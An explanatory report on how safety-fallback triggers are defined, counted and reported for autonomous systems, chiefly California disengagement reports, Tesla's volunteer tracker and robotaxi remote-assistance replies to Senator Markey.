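# How often safety fallbacks trigger in deployed autonomous systems

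## What a safety fallback is and how its triggers are counted

A safety fallback is a backup control that takes over when an autonomous system's main controller seems about to do something unsafe. A self-driving test car has a safety driver at the wheel, a drone may carry a parachute, an industrial robot halts when a person steps too close, and some AI services send suspicious requests to a weaker model than the one the customer chose. These industries have little contact with each other and use different terms, but the arrangement is much the same, and people in each want to know how often the fallback is used.

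Fallback trigger rates are hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the main controller seldom makes errors, or that the safeguard seldom detects them. Operators also count different events under the same name and divide the counts by different amounts of use.

### Policy, monitor and fallback

The *policy* is the controller or model that normally decides what the system does. It can be a neural network, conventional software or, in some aircraft, a human pilot. The *monitor* is the person, rule or classifier that decides when the system should stop following the policy. The *fallback* is whatever takes over at that point.

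The policy proposes an action and the monitor checks it. If the action passes, it goes through unchanged; otherwise the monitor fires and the fallback acts instead. Each such occasion is one *trigger*. The policy usually gets control back later, but not after a fallback such as deploying a parachute in flight. Some monitors check only the situation, not the proposed action. For instance, a monitor may fire whenever someone walks into a robot's workspace, even if the policy was about to do the right thing.

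### Simplex and runtime assurance

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out an engineering form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that she has proved correct. She runs the fast one under a timer, and a small program checks whether its output is in order. The checker also prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or altering items, since otherwise a sorted list of the wrong items would pass. If the output is late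 or out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

That kind of check is rarely possible on a moving machine, because it may be impossible to establish whether a steering command is correct before carrying it out. Sha proposes a weaker check of whether the machine would still be in a condition that the simple controller can handle after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might take the machine outside that range of conditions and allows the rest. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

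*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that region exactly. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. The *recoverable* states are a subset of the admissible ones, and from any of them the simple controller can keep the system inside that subset indefinitely. The difference matters whenever a machine has momentum. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to trigger the fallback well before the system reaches a safety limit.

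Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one type of *runtime assurance*, a term they use for any mechanism that checks an unverified controller's output during operation and alters it where safety requires. Engineers can verify the safeguard once and then change the policy as often as they like, though Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the policy. Simplex switches controllers outright, while other types make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, calls only the switching type runtime assurance and the correcting type a safety filter. Under its definitions, an alarm alone is neither, since runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

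This distinction complicates counting because a filter, unlike a switch, doesn't always produce separate events. It may trim commands slightly for half a journey, so anyone counting its triggers has to choose the smallest correction that counts. Graded fallbacks raise a similar problem. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a neural network steers an aircraft on the ground while independent monitors feed a manager that can select normal running, slow running or a halt. Whether slow running counts as a trigger is a matter of convention.

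The switching design is still used with learned policies. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), software predicts a safety-critical quantity one step ahead, and if the prediction crosses a threshold, a simple linear controller overrides the learned policy. The threshold is below the point at which that controller would run out of force. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines with too little computing power for heavier checking methods.

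### From trigger to recovery

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car is travelling towards the wall at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The policy has not detected the wall, so at every step it proposes holding the car's current speed. Stopping from a speed of *v* takes *v*²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at the start. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates where the proposed action would put the car a tenth of a second later. It accepts the action only if the car could still stop from there at least 5 metres before the wall.

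At 48 metres from the wall, the check passes because the next step brings the car to 46 metres and braking takes 40, which leaves 6. At 46 metres, the check fails because the next step would leave only 4. The monitor fires and the fallback applies the brakes fully. If the fallback keeps control, the car stops four seconds later, 6 metres from the wall.

Whether the fallback keeps control is a design choice. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition is met, and *unlatched* if the policy gets control back as soon as the check passes again. If the latched version releases the car only at a standstill, its log contains one trigger. In the unlatched version, the car brakes to 10 metres per second. At that speed one more step covers only a metre, so the check passes and the policy gets the car back. The policy holds that speed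 for a tenth of a second, which uses up the spare metre, and the monitor fires again. The car still stops safely, 5 metres from the wall, but its log contains two triggers for the same wall.

Engineers call this rapid switching *chatter*, and one way to reduce it is to make the condition for handing back control stricter than the condition for taking over. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, holds the manoeuvre until the flight path is clear. Other latched systems stay engaged until a human resets them. Some designs look more than one step ahead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes one called gatekeeper, which calculates the longest time the policy could keep running with a safe switch to the backup still available, and leaves the policy in control while that time is above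 zero.

### Four kinds of event

A word like "disengagement" or "intervention" can cover four quite different things.

**The policy asks for help.** The system's software decides that it cannot resolve a situation and sends a request to a person. What that person may do varies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or to request a stop, but not to drive. This arrangement, in which the vehicle keeps control of its own driving, is called *remote assistance*. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the system instead issues a "transition demand" and the driver is supposed to take over, according to the copy on the industry site MarkLines. A log can record the time of each request, the reason for it and the answer. The Commission also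 requires manufacturers to document the conditions that set off a request. A company that loosens or tightens those conditions changes its count of requests without changing how well the car drives.

**An automatic monitor overrides the policy.** A rule or classifier decides, and no person need be involved. A useful log records the reading that crossed the threshold, the command the monitor rejected, and how long the fallback had control. The requirements for Auto GCAS include recording data about every activation. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding up the seconds the fallback spends in control. Chatter does not inflate this total much.

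**A human overrides the policy.** The person supervising the system decides to take over, often on a hunch and in under a second. The log records the switch to manual control and any explanation written afterwards. Until April 2026, California's rules defined a reportable *disengagement* as a switch from autonomous mode to a human driver because of a failure or for safety. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) reviews two years of these reports for the US Department of Transportation. Some drivers had taken over purely out of caution. The state had given companies no fixed list of causes, so the level of detail varied widely between companies. The reports also include disengagements that the driving system initiated, which are a different kind of event.

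A safety fallback can stop the system. A vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip brings itself to a *minimal risk condition*, which the Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A robot makes a *protective stop* when a person or object comes too close or the robot exceeds a limit. The system's software usually decides to stop, but an operator can also request it, so one cannot tell from the stop alone who made the decision.

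Vehicle recorders can record these events separately. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes a recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, that stores time-stamped flags for takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and whether the automated system had control. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a set of UN recommendations for the same device, adds departures from the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The first global UN rules for driverless systems were adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They go beyond recording by requiring manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report it (UN News, 2026). Under the Commission's regulation, manufacturers send their in-use data to the approval authorities, which does not necessarily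 make it public.

Even with perfect records, the number of triggers can depend on how they are counted, because one episode can include several kinds of event. Under Regulation 157, if a driver does not respond to a transition demand, the system brings the car to a stop. The demand and the stop can be counted as one trigger or two.

### Trigger rates, false triggers and missed hazards

The *trigger rate* is the number of triggers divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of use the count covers. Exposure is measured in miles, flights, robot hours, sessions or exchanges with a chatbot.

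Two kinds of monitor error affect how to interpret a trigger rate. In a *false trigger*, the monitor fires although the policy would have done no harm. In a *missed hazard*, the monitor does not fire in a dangerous situation. Designers can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other, and which they choose to reduce depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does little harm but a missed person could be badly hurt, with Auto GCAS, where a pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

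Neither error is easy to find in a log. If the policy in the earlier example had detected the wall and was going to brake at 42 metres, it would have stopped with 2 metres to spare. The trigger at 46 metres would then be false, yet its log entry could look the same. To call a trigger false, someone has to judge what would have happened without it, using a simulation or an agreed standard. Under the standard used for Auto GCAS, an activation is not a nuisance if it comes after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Missed hazards are even harder to find, because they leave no entry at all unless something else, such as a collision, reveals them.

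A trigger rate therefore includes the effects of both policy errors and monitor errors, and a short formula can separate the two. Even a correct trigger may not keep the system safe, because the fallback can itself fail. The chance of this is called the fallback's *probability of failure on demand*.

### One log, several rates

An invented log covers two test cars, each with a safety driver on board and a remote operator on call. Car A drives 100 miles in a city centre in 10 hours, over 40 trips. Car B drives 400 miles on a motorway route in 8 hours, over 8 trips.

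| Car | Time | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:10 | Car asks for help behind a parked van | Van leaves before the operator answers |
| A | 11:42 | Car asks for help at a blocked lane | Lane clears before the operator answers |
| A | 14:05 | Automatic monitor brakes for a cyclist | Policy resumes after three seconds |
| A | 16:30 | Car asks for help behind a lorry | Lorry leaves before the operator answers |
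| B | 08:20 | Safety driver takes the wheel at roadworks | Policy resumes after the roadworks |
| B | 10:15 | Automatic monitor brakes behind slow traffic | Policy resumes after five seconds |
| B | 13:40 | Car asks for help with debris ahead | No answer |
| B | 13:41 | Car stops on the hard shoulder | Safety driver restarts it |

Each car has four entries. The rates are as follows, with car A's figure first in each pair.

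| What counts as a trigger | Per 100 miles | Per 100 trips | Per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 4 / 1 | 10 / 50 | 4 / 5 |
| Every entry except requests that resolved themselves | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 50 | 1 / 5 |
| The same, with the 13:40 request and 13:41 stop as one | 1 / 0.75 | 2.5 / 37.5 | 1 / 3.75 |
| Human takeovers only | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 12.5 | 0 / 1.25 |

When every entry is counted, car A's fallback rate is four times car B's per mile, slightly lower per hour and one-fifth as high per trip. The per-mile difference disappears if requests that resolved themselves are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable because nobody had to act, but so is including them, because the policy was stuck each time and the passengers had to wait. The better choice depends on whether the reader cares about danger or about how much the car can do without help, but if two companies choose differently,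 their published figures are not comparable.

The unit of exposure also depends on the purpose. Miles make sense for hazards that come with the road, and hours for faults that come with running time, such as an overheating sensor. A passenger probably cares most about trips. Exposure in any unit should include only use during which the policy was in control and could have set off a trigger. If car B's safety driver had driven 100 of its 400 miles by hand, the rate for all four entries would be 1.33 per 100 miles instead of 1.

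Longer units also make the same behaviour look more frequent. If a content filter fires on 1% of exchanges, independently each time, the share of 20-exchange sessions with at least one trigger is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real triggers probably cluster, because a user who sets off the filter once is likely to ask about the same thing in the next message. Clustering would lower the share of sessions with a trigger, so converting a rate per exchange into a rate per session requires knowing how strongly triggers cluster.

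## Safety drivers taking over in test vehicles

The best-known counts of safety fallbacks in autonomous systems come from California, where from 2014 until April 2026 companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report disengagements. The safety driver does most of the monitoring in these cars.

### How a takeover became a reported disengagement

Most disengagements start when the driver gets uneasy and takes the wheel or when the software hands over control. Companies train their drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, as the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. The software constantly runs diagnostic checks on itself. When one fails, it could usually log a warning or pass the problem to other code to handle, but during testing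 engineers would rather have the car hand over to the driver as a precaution.

After a takeover, engineers try to work out what would have happened without it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, replays the situation in a simulator and lets the software carry on driving. According to Templeton, the simulation may show that the driver worried about nothing, or that the car was about to do something undesirable but harmless, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody nearby. It may also show that the car would have hit something, and the engineers then estimate how badly. Companies make this judgement in private. Templeton noted in 2019 that Waymo had not published its count of necessary takeovers for a long time.

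Manufacturers wrote the reports, so in practice they decided which takeovers to include. Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, they had to report a driver's takeover for safety only if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required it immediately. Switching to manual at the end of a shift didn't count. A takeover out of caution was harder to classify, because it might have seemed necessary at the time and a simulation might later show that it wasn't.

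Reports were due each 1 January and covered the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month, which gave the distance needed to calculate disengagement rates.

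### The last full year and the earlier record

Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's total of 4,498,066 miles, 3,945,171 of them with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

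The counts below come from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which took them from the DMV's data. Each year runs from December to November.

| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 2023–24 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2024–25 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2024–25 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
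| Zoox | 2024–25 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro's rate roughly tripled. Consumer Watchdog presented this as evidence that Nuro's technology was unfit for the robotaxi service it was planning with Uber, whose ballot measure on liability the group opposes. The counts are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The software may have gotten worse, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi, built with the carmaker Lucid, for San Francisco. A new vehicle, harder streets or more nervous drivers would each have raised the count, and the totals don't show which of these explanations is right. They also don't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo, and that comparison includes only 20 Zoox events.

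The earlier figures mix steady progress with jumps that are hard to believe. Waymo's distance between disengagements rose from about 5,600 miles in its 2017 report to about 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub. *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (Matthews, 2019) gives the 2018 rate as 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, over 1.26 million miles. In 2019 Waymo reached 13,219 miles between disengagements and Cruise reached 12,221. Claims Journal reports that this was a 134% rise for Cruise, which implies about 5,200 miles in 2018. In 2020 both companies' figures more than doubled, to 29,945 miles for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021).

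Waymo's latest figure is about a third below its figure for 2020. I would guess that the mix of vehicles and places in its test fleet changed, not that its cars got worse, since it was taking safety drivers out of them over those years. Once a vehicle and an area work well enough, a company can move them to a deployment permit, which did not require it to count disengagements. That would leave the test fleet with the new vehicles, new software and new places.

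Apple's cars averaged 1.1 miles between disengagements in 2018 and about 118 in 2019, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. This hundredfold improvement probably came more from a change in what Apple tested or counted than from better driving.

### Why companies and analysts distrust the figure

Companies had some freedom over what to report. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* warns that some disclosed events while others left out nearly identical ones. The written causes did little to clarify these differences. Matthews found that Waymo attributed disengagements to unwanted manoeuvres, failures to detect objects and reckless road users, while Apple gave reasons such as "manual takeover", which only restates that the driver took over. Khan and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their review for the US Department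 of Transportation.

Companies' disengagement rates also depended on where they chose to test. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, among hills and cable cars, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs or on freeways. One developer quoted by The Robot Report said it chose difficult streets because "we get better faster" there. Looking for failures in order to fix them is a good use of test miles, but it makes a company's rate worse. Engineers also sometimes disengage on purpose to check that a system works. A company that cared mostly about its rate could improve it by driving on quiet roads or doing its difficult testing in another state.

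The figures also left out cars in regular commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits. A 2024 bill, LegiScan's *CA AB3061*, would have required reports for those cars too, but the DMV's February 2026 release confirms that no such requirement existed. The reports also excluded simulation, private roads and systems below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the car drives itself without constant supervision, though a person must take over when asked.

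Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure over what to do in the moment. A driver can improve the rate by delaying a takeover, which makes testing more dangerous, or by driving manually wherever the road looks difficult. In 2019, Aurora's test cars drove only 13,429 of their 39,729 miles autonomously, though the company may have had other reasons for driving manually.

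Waymo said publicly that the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Both companies criticized the metric even though they had some of the best figures in the state.

### The case for counting takeovers anyway

Claims Journal noted that when the 2019 figures came out, they were the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the US public. Without them, outsiders would have had to rely on what companies chose to announce. The Robot Report wrote that the DMV said it was suspending Pegasus Technology Holdings' testing permit after the company failed to file a report for 2023.

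Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous transport, thought some of the industry's objections were valid and others "disingenuous". Companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but the rule required them to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, and he thought their descriptions were inadequate. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive wanted policymakers to define when a safety driver should take over and to require more detail on how the car was behaving.

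The DMV's February 2026 release describes the figures as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and a spokesman said much the same when the 2019 figures appeared. Most of the objections don't apply to a more modest use, which is tracking one company over successive software versions while the vehicle, the streets and the instructions to drivers stay the same. The company knows whether these conditions held, but a reader of the annual totals usually doesn't.

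### What replaced disengagements in April 2026

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why it dropped disengagements. The DMV agreed with companies' argument that, of the measures under discussion, disengagements had the least direct connection with safety, because drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons.

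The document describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. The rule actually covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. The DMV may have been thinking of what companies filed in practice, but in part of its case for abolition it was still arguing against a broader rule than the one in force.

Three kinds of event have replaced disengagements in company reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which ones a company files, depending on its permit.

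| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Level 5 cars do not need a person ready to take over, and neither do Level 4 cars when they operate in the conditions their manufacturer designed them for.

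A "system failure", in full a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company with test drivers reports one only if a driver took over in response. Reports from test cars give the time, the position to four decimal places and a cause from a set list. Companies must also report failures in Level 3 cars that customers are already using, but for privately owned cars in non-commercial use they may leave out when and where the failure happened.

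Less obviously, the new rule may exclude takeovers prompted by bad driving decisions. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are all working, but it misjudges a cyclist's speed and begins to turn across her path, so the safety driver grabs the wheel. The old rule made this reportable because safe operation required the takeover, but under the new rule it is reportable only if the manufacturer considers the misjudgement a malfunction. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), told the DMV that the new term seemed "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement". I think this is the change's most serious drawback, because such takeovers are direct evidence of how good the driving policy is.

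An **immobilization** occurs when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and cannot continue driving. The old reports covered only test cars, so this measure includes commercial robotaxis for the first time. It also covers whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The SFMTA welcomed much of this but pointed to a gap in the definition. A car waiting for a response to a request for remote assistance might not count as unable to continue, even if it waits in the road for half an hour.

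**Hard braking.** On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, a company must report braking in autonomous mode that exceeds 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. Half a second at 5 metres per second squared slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake somewhat harder or longer than the minimum. The hypothetical car in the previous section, which braked from 20 metres per second to a standstill, would not have met the reporting threshold because it braked at exactly 5 metres per second squared.

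Nobody has to judge whether such an event was necessary, which removes most of the earlier leeway in reporting. The measure also captures cases that disengagements cannot, in which the car detects a hazard late and avoids a crash without a takeover. The report includes the type of object the car was braking for, the object's distance and closing speed, and how hard the car braked.

Hard braking can be a sign of good or bad driving. The car may have responded perfectly to a child who ran into the road, or it may have been going too fast past a school. The DMV had planned to make companies describe the contributing factors and what they did about them, but dropped this because it would have required too much manual review. A bigger problem is that the reports cover only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The SFMTA noted that San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving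 has taken place, has virtually no such roads apart from freeways. It asked the DMV to include at least any braking that involved a possible encounter with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The DMV's reason for the threshold was that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, which is true of rear-end collisions but doesn't address the risk to pedestrians in front of the car.

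Some errors would not show up in any of the three measures. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car that enters a closed lane at a steady speed may not brake hard, get stuck or register a fault. Since 1 July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car, which the company must normally pass to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices can bring such errors to light, but only if an officer is there.

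Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures from them by early December. The SFMTA had already raised concerns about the DMV moving away from its tradition of giving independent researchers access to data about events on public roads. The last annual reports covered events only through November 2025, and the DMV repealed the old rule before the next ones were due, so takeovers from the following months may never appear in any public count.

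### Takeovers in cars that owners supervise

Far more people supervise a self-driving system in their own car than as a job. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has more public takeover data than any other system. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches and stays ready to intervene. California never required disengagement reports for FSD because it falls below Level 3.

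Tesla has reported very few autonomous test miles in California. In an early round of reports, it listed 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every 3 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog. It added one 12-mile drive in 2019, with no reported disengagements, and has logged no autonomous test miles there since, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Tesla does not publish takeover data from customers' cars. Electrek infers that the company tracks miles between disengagements but chooses not to share the figure, because Tesla itself has mentioned the measure.

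The public instead has the FSD Community Tracker, to which owners volunteer records of their drives. A disengagement means the owner had to turn the wheel, brake, or press the accelerator firmly because the car was braking for no reason. It is critical if safety was at stake, for example if the car was about to run a red light or was on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane or drove discourteously. A light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along counts only as an intervention. The owner both monitors the car and classifies the event afterwards, and nobody replays it in a simulator.

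Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has treated the tracker as good evidence when its results were favourable. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he praised its jump from 85 to 724 highway miles per critical intervention between versions 12.5 and 13.2. Later figures for version 13, covering all roads, were around 400 miles. These came from a small sample. Electrek counted 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9, which at that rate is about a hundred critical disengagements, while Tesla claims to have data on 4.5 billion miles of FSD driving.

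Small samples also made the next version's figures unreliable. Version 14.1 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell sharply as version 14.2 went out to many more cars. The blogger Roth extracted the underlying data for 387 volunteers in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* and attributes most of the drop to arithmetic. If volunteers have driven 9,000 miles on a new version with one critical disengagement, a second one the next day cuts the figure to about 4,500. By June 2026 the tracker's average for version 14 was about 1,950 miles, still roughly five times the figure for version 13.

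Roth also tested whether inexperienced users had lowered the figure. When he removed everyone with less than 50 miles, the share of drives free of critical disengagements moved by at most half a percentage point, so he rejected the idea. That seems too quick to me. If 99% of drives are free of critical disengagements, a half-point change means that the share with one has fallen or risen by half. His comparison of the same drivers on both versions is a better design, and 12 of 17 improved or held steady. But it could include only people who had a critical disengagement on both versions, which leaves out anyone whose critical disengagements had stopped.

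He also emphasizes that 76% of the volunteer records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the percentage depends on how far people drove as much as on how well the car did. At one event per 1,950 miles, about 77% of people who drove 500 miles each would see none, assuming the events were independent.

Roth describes the volunteers as mostly experienced and motivated FSD users in North America, so they are not typical drivers. They may know which junctions to avoid, or may wait a little longer before intervening to see whether the car copes. Either habit would make the software look better than it is, while frustrated owners who log only bad days would make it look worse. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reports that, since version 14.3.3, the car's screen has also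 shown the miles driven since the last intervention. This gives every owner a small version of the incentive that worried Urmson.

These differences make it risky to compare Tesla's figures with Waymo's. Roth compares the 1,950 miles with the roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements that he takes as Waymo's level when it removed its safety drivers. After adjusting for road type, he finds a gap of about 25-fold. The real gap could be wider, because Waymo's drivers had instructions to take over early and Tesla's owners have no such training, so the same software would probably produce fewer takeovers with an owner at the wheel. But Tesla's owners also use FSD wherever they need to drive, including on roads that a robotaxi company would not yet attempt, which could make the gap narrower.

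## Help requests and stops in driverless cars

Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over from the software. Instead, the car can send a question to an employee in a remote office, or it can stop. Robotaxis do both routinely, but when a US senator asked seven companies in 2026 how often their cars needed help, none gave a figure.

### A request from start to finish

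The replies to the senator, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, are among the fullest public accounts of how remote assistance works. His office released them as a single file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora.

According to Waymo's letter in the same file, a car that meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle blocking part of the street, sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Agents take the next request from any car in the fleet rather than watching particular cars. The car stays in control of its driving while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before an agent answers. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they need to look at the scene.

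The agent may answer a question or suggest a path around the obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

Many requests have little to do with danger. Waymo's agents also check whether a car is empty or needs cleaning, and the software sometimes requests more context when it could have continued without it. A raw count of requests therefore includes these cases along with those where the car had real difficulty.

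Other companies' cars request help under different conditions. When a Motional car finds unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops, then sends a request with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blockage. May Mobility's agents approve choices that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Unlike a request from a Waymo car, which may have no visible effect, a request from a Motional car usually means the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

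### Stopping and recovery

If the connection fails or nobody answers, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Under Aurora's safety requirements, an unanswered request should not affect the truck's safety, and the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop. If agents cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays there and the company may send staff. A US-based Waymo team deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

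A car may stop in an unsafe place, such as a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. For these cases, Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its operators more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its route or reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets an operator quickly move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

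Remote driving has an advantage over an advice-only system if the car is blocking an ambulance, because an advice-only car that cannot find a safe way to follow the advice stays where it is. But an advice-only car also checks the human's advice before acting on it, which matters because the human sees the road through a delayed video link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

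The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Nuro's was 200 milliseconds. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Tesla gave no figure, although delay matters more for its system than for the others.

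A remote takeover at Tesla also differs from a request for advice, because a human overrides the policy, as in a disengagement, but from outside the car. Tesla announced in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the total had passed a million miles by 3 September. Tesla told Markey in a letter that remote driving happens "in rare cases" but did not say how often.

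### Seven answers about frequency

Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026, each with 14 questions. In one question, he asked how often remote assistance sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them led to human input that changed the car's driving plan.

| Company | Reply on frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies", and the company is confident in its procedures |
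| May Mobility | It changes constantly as the technology improves, figures from different companies are not comparable, and the information is confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to about 6% |
| Nuro | No rate, because details could harm security or privacy or disclose proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets for some of the inquiries |
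| Waymo | The rate per mile has fallen, the raw number is "not material", and the specific data is confidential |
| Zoox | No rate, only that cars send a request when they need additional input |

Waymo keeps detailed figures on help requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing. In its reply to Markey, it argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about how well the system performs, because the car resolves the "vast majority" of them itself. That is a good reason not to rely on the raw number alone, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which would have dealt with much of the problem. "Vast majority" is too vague to replace that share. If a fleet made one request per mile, an agent would answer one every 3.3 miles if the cars resolved 70% themselves, and one every 100 miles if they resolved 99%.

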